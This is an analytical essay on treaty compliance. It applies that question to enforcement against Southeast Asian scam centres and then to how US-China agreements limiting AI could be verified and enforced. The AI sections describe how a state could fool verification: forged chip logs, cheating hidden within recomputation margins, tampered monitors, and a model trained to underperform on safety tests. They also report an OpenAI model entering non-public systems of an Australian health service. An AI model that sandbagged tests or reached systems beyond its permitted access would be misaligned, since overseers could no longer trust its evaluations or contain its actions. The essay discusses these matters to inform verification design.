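Scholars of international law have long disagreed about why states break agreements. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove this or its opposite. They argue that following an existing rule saves officials from reassessing its drawbacks each time, that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials feel some obligation to obey the law.

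Chayes and Chayes argue that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. More often, they fail to comply because its wording is unclear, they lack the means to carry it out, or the necessary changes take time. They contrast a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which any government can obey by doing nothing, with a treaty on air pollution, which requires governments to control power stations and drivers. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.

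Scam centres are a problem of this second type, because a government has to control private criminals. Even rich states can fail to control private actors. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is usually high, but suspect that many treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

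Deeper treaties tempt states more strongly to cheat. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each could gain G by cheating once. If the other responds by suspending cooperation for T periods, the cheat loses a benefit B in each of them. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where δ is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period. Downs and his co-authors set δ at 0.95, so even a permanent breakdown costs the cheat only 19 times B. In their example both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts these by 5 per cent needs a punishment of two periods, and no punishment of this kind can sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

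Their historical cases include Japan's battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of means can explain that. They also describe a rule that required oil tankers to carry pollution-reducing equipment. Compliance was almost perfect, partly because ports could detain any tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Inspectors could also check the equipment far more easily than they could catch a ship discharging oil at sea.

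### What the theories predict for scam centres

If Chayes and Chayes are right, host states should enforce better as they get clearer rules, equipment and time, and enforcement should be weakest where the state is weakest. The argument of Downs and colleagues implies that host states will readily do what is easy for them, such as passing laws and deporting callers, but will prosecute well-connected owners only when protecting them does the state more harm than good.

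Cambodia fits the second prediction better. Fraud and forced labour were already crimes there, so unclear rules can't explain the years of inaction, and the crackdown grew much faster than a police force can learn new skills. The authorities deported tens of thousands of foreigners, but by August 2026 they had arrested only 15 senior officials and officers. Scam callers far outnumber the officials who protect them, but 15 is still a small number for such a large industry.

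Madagascar fits the first prediction better, because it accepted foreign help within months and says it wants more. Dubai is harder to place, because it has a rich and capable police force yet hosted at least nine scam centres until April 2026. Its police may not have known about them, since the victims were abroad and complained to their own police.

The two theories are closer on this subject than they first appear. Chayes and Chayes write that if violations are endemic, the original bargain probably didn't reflect the interests of the states bound by it. A host state has to do the work of closing a compound, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Penalties could give it a reason to act, but so could aid, trade or help with prisons. Downs and his co-authors also concede that new ideas and changing prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution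 combined.

### What happened after foreign pressure

| Date | Pressure and target | What followed | Other reasons for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | US puts Cambodia in the lowest tier of its trafficking rankings | Police sweeps in Sihanoukville from August | Complaints from Taiwan, Vietnam and others about trafficked citizens |
| October 2022 | FATF blacklists Myanmar | Compounds on the Thai border kept growing | Civil war had weakened state control |
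| October 2023 to January 2024 | China demands action against the ruling families of Kokang | The families lost the district, and Myanmar handed leading members to China | Rebel armies wanted the territory |
| December 2023 | Britain sanctions Saw Chit Thu, leader of the Karen militia | Compounds in his area stayed open | The army needed his troops |
| September 2024 | US sanctions Ly Yong Phat | Cambodia's government defended him | He was a senator for the ruling party |
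| 5 February 2025 | Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet to five border areas | Release of about 7,000 workers | Chinese pressure on Thailand and the militias |
| May 2025 | US sanctions the Karen National Army | Construction continued, and the army raided KK Park in October | Regional summit and coming election |
| 14 October 2025 | US and Britain sanction Chen Zhi and Prince Group | Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026 | Chinese request, and war with Thailand |
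| 27 November 2025 | South Korea sanctions 15 people and 132 organisations | Cambodia returned 73 Koreans in January 2026 | Talks between the two governments since October |

The table covers prominent cases, and it can't prove that any one measure worked, because governments tend to apply pressure at the same time, when a problem is already in the news. The Thai power cuts are an example. In January 2025 traffickers lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand and took him to a compound in Myanmar. His case frightened Chinese tourists, and a senior Chinese police official travelled to Thailand to demand action. Thailand cut the power on the day its prime minister left for Beijing.

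The power cuts show that Thailand had a means of pressure it had not fully used. But the compounds' operators soon found generators and satellite internet, which they could afford. China's demands in Kokang achieved more because rebel armies were ready to take the district by force. No such force was available on most of the Thai border.

American sanctions freeze whatever the target owns in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with it. Banks elsewhere often refuse the target too, because they need access to dollars. Sanctions hurt a businessman with property in London more than a militia leader who collects rent in cash. The trafficking ranking, a blunter measure, allows the United States to withhold some aid, but presidents often waive the penalty, and Myanmar's military had little American aid to lose.

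FATF puts countries with weak money-laundering controls on a grey list and the worst cases on a blacklist. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that listing can pressure governments to change policy because banks and investors may restrict capital to listed countries. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that cast doubt on this mechanism, but presents them as work in progress. Governments might also respond because listing embarrasses them or because officials want to show progress to their peers.

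Cambodia was on FATF's grey list from February 2019 to February 2023, while its scam compounds multiplied. It got off the list by improving its laws and financial supervision, as FATF had asked. The listing may therefore have achieved what FATF wanted while doing little about the compounds. Even if banks react as Morse describes, a listing raises costs for every importer in the country, and the officials who protect a compound may hardly notice. Sanctions avoid that problem by targeting a named person.

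The Philippines may be a more successful case. In July 2024, while his government was trying to get off the grey list, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr banned offshore gambling companies, some of which had served as cover for scam centres. The country left the list in February 2025. But Marcos also faced a domestic scandal over one such company, and China had long demanded a ban.

### The months before Chen Zhi's surrender

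Police in Beijing set up a task force on Prince Group in 2020, but its founder, Chen, kept his Cambodian citizenship and his position as an adviser to the country's leaders for another five years. He became much harder to protect after 14 October 2025, when the United States announced his indictment and sanctioned 146 people and companies in his network. Britain froze his London property, including a £12 million mansion and an office building worth about £100 million.

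The damage spread to Cambodia's financial system within days. Customers queued to withdraw money from Prince Bank, and the central bank tried to reassure them. Singapore's police seized assets worth more than S$150 million ($115 million) on 30 October, and authorities in Taiwan and Hong Kong took similar action in early November. Morse's argument about markets fits these weeks better than it fits Cambodia's years on the grey list, although the trigger was sanctions and criminal charges.

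South Korea added its own pressure after a Korean student was tortured and died in Cambodia that August. Public anger in Seoul peaked in October. The government banned travel to parts of Cambodia, flew home 64 detained Koreans and agreed with Phnom Penh to set up a joint police team. In November it imposed its first sanctions over transnational crime.

The United States put less consistent pressure on Cambodia than the indictment suggests. On 26 October, 12 days after prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump signed a trade agreement with Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur. His administration also lifted an arms embargo on the country. Cambodia could reasonably conclude that its relations with the United States did not depend on handing over Chen.

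China's influence grew at the end of the year. Fighting between Cambodia and Thailand resumed in early December, and the Thai army attacked sites it described as scam centres. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 27 December, and China then hosted both foreign ministers for two days of talks. Cambodia handed Chen over on 6 January, eight days after the talks ended. Its interior ministry said he was arrested after several months of joint investigation with China, which suggests police were preparing the arrest before the December fighting.

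The American and British measures best explain why Chen became a burden in late 2025, because China's earlier interest had not ended his protection. China's request best explains why he went to China. It is harder to say whether either would have been enough alone. China might have asked for Chen in 2025 anyway, or it might have asked only after the indictment threatened to bring what he knew about officials before an American court.

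The case supports the prediction by Downs et al. in one respect, since Cambodia gave up a protected owner once protecting him had become damaging. But the state that applied the most pressure did not get the suspect, and Cambodia could remove him without prosecuting whoever had protected him.

### Whether Chinese pressure protects only Chinese victims

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in July 2025 that China had cracked down selectively on scam centres that defrauded Chinese people. In its view, criminal groups learned from this that Americans and other foreigners were safer targets. Some American officials also accuse Beijing of using the crackdowns to deepen its control over Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai* (2026).

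There is good evidence that China puts its own citizens first. Its campaign in Kokang destroyed groups that had mainly defrauded Chinese people, and most of the later job advertisements from Myawaddy specified American targets. Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026) describes a more recent case that began with an investigation by police in China's Jilin province. The ring allegedly defrauded elderly people, and the suspected funds exceeded 6 billion yuan ($888 million). Police in Laos, Singapore and Cambodia helped catch 156 of the suspects.

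Other governments have similar priorities. American prosecutors also concentrate on people who defraud Americans, and South Korea brought home Koreans accused of defrauding Koreans. The evidence is weaker for the more serious accusation, that China tolerates fraud against foreigners. Criminal groups could have turned to Americans because Americans are richer, or because AI translation made them easier to deceive. China National News reports in *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"* that Andrew Bailey, co-deputy director of the FBI, said the bureau had found clear links to Chinese criminal groups but no evidence that Chinese officials operate or direct the compounds.

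Beijing presents its campaign against telecom fraud as a service to everyone. Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026) reports that China works with more than 30 countries, and that over 20,000 suspects had been returned in 2026 by September through its cooperation with Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and others. That month China launched an international alliance against telecom and cyber fraud with 46 founding members. *Chinese-Funded Interpol Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 5,800 Arrests* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Chinese government also paid for INTERPOL's Operation First Light 2026. Police from many countries took part, so at least some of the benefit went to foreign victims.

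Even a campaign of this size can leave foreigners exposed to fraud. Xinhua acknowledges that crackdowns in South-East Asia have pushed fraud groups towards the Middle East, Africa and Central America, and groups that move can also switch to different victims. China could answer the accusation by publishing how many of the suspects it has prosecuted had defrauded foreigners. The evidence so far shows that China gives priority to Chinese victims, but not that it deliberately redirects fraud towards foreigners.

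### American and Chinese police

The United States and China have worked together on scam centres at least once. In April 2026, Dubai's police raided at least nine centres and arrested 275 people in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security. Thai police arrested one more person. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) calls the cooperation unprecedented, and Xinhua describes it as the first joint operation by the police of the three countries.

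The centres had defrauded Americans, so the operation counts against the claim that China helps only when the victims are Chinese. But the American announcement gives no details of China's contribution, although it describes what the Dubai police, the Thai police and Meta did. American prosecutors charged four of the 276 people arrested, as well as two fugitives. The Record noted that the Justice Department did not explain what happened to the rest of those arrested, some of whom may have been trafficking victims.

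There is no record of a joint raid on scam centres in 2025. FBI Director Kash Patel travelled to Beijing that November, mainly to discuss fentanyl. He returned in 2026 and agreed with Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, to cooperate more closely on cybercrime and fugitives. StratNews Global's *China, US Boost Police Cooperation Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that each country had just sent the other a fugitive, although they have no extradition treaty. Both fugitives were wanted for violent crimes, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether China would hand over a fraud suspect, especially a Chinese citizen.

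The United States and China had another chance to cooperate in Madagascar, with worse results. Radio France Internationale described the operation there as a joint effort by American, Chinese and Malagasy authorities. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) announced on 9 September that its team had helped take down the 13 compounds. Xinhua's account credits only Chinese and Malagasy police. The first 50 suspects had just left for China. *Scam centres relocated from Cambodia operate in Madagascar*, an AFP report in Kenya's The Standard, later put the number of Chinese nationals handed over at 148.

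By late October the Justice Department was complaining publicly about these transfers. It had charged Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian, and five others with stealing more than $516,000 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the money went to people in China, so Chinese police may now hold witnesses and records that the American case needs. The department also wanted to interview 15 of Wa's workers, who said he had trafficked and abused them and were apparently still in a Malagasy jail.

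The United States has asked Madagascar to extradite all six defendants, though it is unclear whether they are still there. The five charged with Wa come from Cameroon, Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda, so China cannot claim any of the six as its nationals. If Madagascar has them and hands them over, its earlier transfers will look like ordinary deportations to a home country. A refusal would weaken that explanation, although Madagascar might refuse because it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

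## How agreements on dangerous AI capabilities could be verified and enforced

The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, have no agreement that limits what either may build, but researchers have described in some detail how inspectors could verify compliance with one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how each government could confirm that the other was complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. Both reports assume that a well-resourced state might cheat.

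### What an agreement could restrict

| Restriction | What inspectors need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a size limit | How many chips a state has and what they computed | Hidden chips, or one training run spread over many sites |
| Models with specified cyber or biological abilities | How a model performs in tests | The model in use may not be the one in the test |
| Release of model weights | Whether copies have left the developer's control | Nobody can recall a copy |
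| Access by criminals or terrorists | Who uses a model, and how well the developer protects it from theft | Customer and security records are confidential |

A limit on training size is the easiest to express in numbers. Developers estimate the total number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁶. But size is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Scher and Thiergart chose it as an example partly because better rules are hard to write. One such rule would require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that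 a system is safe.

A rule about what a model can do addresses the danger more directly. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. Inspectors would have to trust the test and make sure the developer had not trained the model to do badly on it.

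If publishing model weights were banned, anyone could see when a developer had done it, so inspectors would mainly have to look for theft and secret transfers. However, such a ban would be unpopular in both the US and China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that almost all Chinese models are open, and that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open models.

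The two governments have more in common on keeping AI models away from non-state groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks with China, named this as an aim after President Trump met President Xi in May 2026. The United States can already restrict access to American models under its own law. In June it ordered the developer Anthropic to limit foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable, but only approved American users could use Mythos. China would find it hard to confirm from outside who those users were.

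### The dispute over measurable limits

A limit needs a measure that all parties accept, and two leading American developers disagree about one. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

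perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't require inspectors to judge which tasks are dangerous. They could test every model on the same unpublished text, but would have to adjust the scores because developers divide text into tokens differently.

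Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without improving its prediction of text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

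Kaplan's objection would be even stronger for a treaty, since a state that wanted to cheat could assign a whole laboratory to gaming the score. Negotiators could add tests of particular abilities, but each test would give the parties something else to dispute. Baker and colleagues also point out that inspectors may confirm that a model is within a technical limit without knowing whether the limit prevents the harm.

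### Finding and counting the chips

Most verification proposals depend on compute, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies can make those chips. Baker and colleagues consider only activity on that scale. This leaves ordinary users alone, but it also misses whatever a small group could do with a model it has already downloaded.

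Verification could begin with a register in which each state declares its AI chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think states could start this immediately, because it needs no new technology. The visits would show rivals where a country's computing power is and how much it has, which its armed forces might prefer to keep secret. A state could cheat by smuggling chips or never declaring them, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory.

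Looking for secret data centres is less reliable. Large ones use a lot of electricity and may be visible from space, but as with scam compounds, satellite images can't show what happens inside. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, each of which is easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

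A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer, and using several servers can narrow down the area. This method reveals only a rough location and requires no site visit. But someone who extracted the key could have a machine near the server reply in place of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably can't be used until chips have better security.

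### Checking what the chips did

A chip in a declared data centre can still be used in a forbidden training run. Under compute accounting, the operator records every job. Inspectors confirm as many of the records as they can, then work out whether the unconfirmed chip time would be enough for a violation.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. A run that reaches the limit then takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 40,000 chips has about 86 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm 90 per cent of its records, fewer than 9 million chip-hours remain unverified, far too few for such a run. But nine such data centres with the same gap would have about 78 million unverified chip-hours, which is enough, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across a whole country.

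Inspectors could check a training record by repeating part of the computation. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 50 of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. With only 5 fakes, the chance would be about 27 per cent.

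This check exposes the model, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would have to run it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors must allow some margin, and a cheat could hide changes within it. Baker and colleagues say that testing for data and code built to fool such a check is an unsolved problem.

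Inspectors could learn something about a computing job without seeing its code by attaching devices to the equipment around the chips. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. Sensors record power use and similar signals to give a separate estimate of how much computing took place. Some versions of these devices would fit existing data centres. But the raw data could reveal a great deal about the model, so both sides would have to examine the devices and agree on how to keep the analysis confidential. A cheat might also tamper with the devices or disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that researchers still had to solve several technical problems.

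Security features inside the chip would give inspectors the most detailed information. The chip could refuse to start with unapproved software and keep a protected log of its work. Some of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. Using them for verification requires much more trust, because a government would be relying on a chip whose designer or manufacturer might answer to a rival government. Anyone who found a flaw could falsify the log, and states might have to replace older chips.

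Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that run a model for customers send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could then serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough. Someone could still evade the limit by adding a hidden cable or finding a training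 method that needs less communication.

### Testing a model that stays secret

A developer will not hand its best model to a rival government for testing, and the testers may not want to reveal their test questions about biological weapons. Both sides could use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code they have approved. The model and the questions go in encrypted, and only the agreed result comes out. Inspectors could also compare the tested model's files with those of the model in use, to check that the developer had not submitted a weaker one for testing.

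Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced state. Better hardware would not improve the tests themselves, so even a perfectly secure test would be unreliable if nobody knew how to measure the dangerous ability well.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A large AI project needs many engineers, and any of them could reveal a violation that instruments missed. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their accounts. A whistleblower programme could let staff report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps a reward. Both methods have precedents in other fields and require no new technology, so states could introduce them quickly.

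Engineers know about trade secrets as well as violations, so Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the reports private and limited to compliance. They are unsure how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. A government could restrict a secret project to a few trusted people or threaten anyone who talks. Better lie detection might help in interviews, but governments could also abuse it.

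Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without the target state's consent. They may be the only ones who can find a site its government has never declared. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing the source, so other countries have to decide whether to believe the agency. The suspected state will also regard the spying as hostile.

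Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. In principle, any one of them could verify compliance if fully developed, and a cheat would have to evade all six. For now, states could probably evade the technical ones. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of work, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement that took effect soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors in data centres, conversations with staff and spying. These methods would have a reasonable chance of exposing a huge training run at a declared site, but a much smaller chance of exposing a modest one at a hidden site.

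### What could happen after a violation

The most direct penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. The United States already restricts sales to China, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. Chinese customers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

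These controls leave the United States with less leverage, because it can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. A long ban also gives China more reason to make its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might be able to replace broad bans with narrower rules if inspectors could confirm how customers used exported chips. China would then have legal imports to lose if it broke an agreement.

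Chips already in place would keep working after a ban unless someone could switch them off remotely. A device that monitors a chip might also be able to switch it off, but few governments would accept equipment that let a rival shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution about combining verification with enforcement and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

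Sanctions are another option, though they would hurt a company with customers abroad more than a military laboratory with a state budget.

The other parties could also stop observing the limit themselves. This needs no court or vote, but it brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Under the inequality in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's theory, the threat of this response would not deter a violation if the gain exceeded everything the cheat would lose when cooperation ended. A forbidden system that gave its owner a lasting military lead could offer such a gain.

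Penalties also require evidence, and a state may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define such a refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the state is hiding something, as happens in nuclear inspections. They could then penalize the state without proving what inspectors would have found.

Both reports cover enforcement at much less length than verification, and Scher and Thiergart expressly leave it out. One likely reason is that an engineer can design a network tap without knowing which country will cheat, while the right penalty depends on who cheated and which allies would support a response. Verification also comes up earlier because both reports start from the problem of getting states to sign, and a government may never agree to a limit if it can't check its rival's compliance.

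### The incident channel and the US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

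The talks resumed under Trump. In September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

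After Xi's visit to Washington later in the month, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes both measures as part of a summit that produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

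*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the United States and China did not explain which incidents would call for an alert. By mid-November they had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A recent incident shows how hard it is to set the threshold for an alert. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. China might want to know that an American model had entered a system outside the company, even if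 the United States saw no reason to report it.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected China and the United States to discuss at their November AI talks what counts as a major risk, which events they must report and how quickly. It also called for consequences if a government failed to report. Bessent wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

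It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session, and a Caixin caption on 24 November still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

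The main AI result from Shenzhen was a pledge about weapons. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then described the agreement as covering major military operations, which is much narrower. In Xinhua's account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and did not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because the main evidence that a person approved an attack would be in the attacker's own military records.

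### Binding limits or an exchange of practices

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange between technical experts. Each government would describe how it tests models for cyber and weapons risks and how it reduces those risks, and neither would have to give anything up. They point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which each side made because it already thought the policy wise. They think red lines and limits on releases might follow only after the two governments had built some trust. They regard export controls as a separate question from cooperation on AI risks, so they want to keep them out of the talks. They also advise against pressing China to restrict its open models, because China would see this as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive.

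Other specialists expect more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would limit Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

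The argument for binding limits is that a government that delays a powerful system may fall behind unless its rival delays too. Learning about the rival's testing methods doesn't change that, though it can lead a government to test its own models more carefully, which loses it little. Baker and colleagues add that competition tempts even well-meaning developers to neglect safety, and that some leading companies have already fallen short of voluntary commitments.

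An exchange of practices suits the current state of verification better than a binding limit, since neither government could yet be confident of catching a determined cheat. An exchange would do little about a race to build the most dangerous systems, where each side's restraint depends on the other's, but the two governments could use it to improve the tools that a binding limit would need. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat each method. For instance, American and Chinese engineers could try to fool each other's network taps while running an old model that neither country needs to protect.

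## What the fraud record predicts about AI agreements

Nearly every government condemns fraud, yet scam centres still steal billions of dollars a year. Fighting fraud is politically easier than limiting AI capabilities that some governments want, but the practical work is often no easier. The fraud record therefore doesn't show that governments will do even worse at limiting AI.

### Reasoning from an easy case

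In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed that a well-chosen "crucial case" could test a whole theory. Levy's *Case Studies* explains that failure in a very favourable case seriously damages a theory, while success in a very unfavourable one is impressive. Levy calls reasoning from a hard case the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York and therefore anywhere. The argument from fraud to AI is the inverse, that if governments can't cooperate on fraud, they can't cooperate on anything harder.

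The theory under test is that governments will work together to stop something they all condemn. Suppose an observer gives it a 50 per cent chance of being true. She thinks cooperation on fraud has a 90 per cent chance of success if the theory is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. If cooperation then fails, her confidence in the theory should fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If cooperation succeeds, her confidence should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. These probabilities are only examples, but they illustrate why failure against fraud is a good reason to doubt that shared condemnation is enough, while success would be only a modest reason for optimism about AI.

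Levy adds that such a test needs a theory that makes fairly precise predictions, reliable measurements, and a decision in advance about what would count as failure. The fraud record falls short on all three. For example, no government said beforehand how far losses had to fall, and outsiders still dispute which compounds have closed.

Coppedge (2007), in *Case Studies Are for Intensive Testing and Theory Development, Not Extensive Testing*, doubts that political science has any crucial cases, because political events have many causes and chance plays a part. He thinks one case can suggest a general rule, but only a large sample can test it. He considers a single case much better for choosing between rival explanations of that case, since each explanation implies many details that researchers can check.

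The fraud record is detailed enough to show why some governments acted and others didn't. A researcher can then ask whether a government would have the same reasons under an AI agreement. Coppedge's caution still applies, because the record can't establish how states treat agreements in general.

### What the pessimistic argument assumes

The argument from fraud to AI has three premises: that states have failed to control cross-border fraud, that fraud is the easier problem, and that the causes of the failure would also affect an AI agreement.

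States have failed in the sense that reported losses keep rising and few owners of scam centres have faced trial. But nobody knows how high losses would be without the work of police and banks. Cooperation has worked fairly well when a regulated company holds the money or the data. It has worked worst when police need help from a host state that is unwilling to give it.

The causes of failure in fraud enforcement apply only partly to AI agreements. Madagascar lacked investigators and prison space, but the United States and China would be unlikely to break an AI agreement for lack of either. Bribery explains much of the protection that scam centres enjoyed in Cambodia and Myanmar, but a government that secretly trained a prohibited model would probably be following its own policy. Slow responses to evidence requests would matter less under a treaty with its own inspectors.

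The fraud record's lesson about self-interest is the one that applies best to AI agreements. Cambodia handed over Chen Zhi once protecting him had begun to hurt its own interests, and a government tempted to break an AI agreement would also weigh its gain against how others could respond. That record is therefore more useful for understanding incentives than for estimating how often AI agreements would fail.

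### Where fraud is easier and where AI is easier

Whether fraud is the easier problem depends on the kind of AI agreement. Fraud policing has much in common with an agreement against misuse by criminals and terrorists, but much less with a mutual limit on what states themselves may build.

| Feature | Fraud | Misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists | Mutual limits on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Hundreds of thousands of workers, many small groups | Anyone with access to a capable model | A few governments and leading developers |
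| Likely violator | Private criminals, some with official protection | Private criminals or terrorists | The state itself, or a company it supports |
| Shared condemnation | Nearly universal | Strong for attacks, weaker for the tools | Weak, because each state may want the capability |
| Physical traces | Compounds, telephones, payments, victims | Few before an attack | Chips and large data centres |
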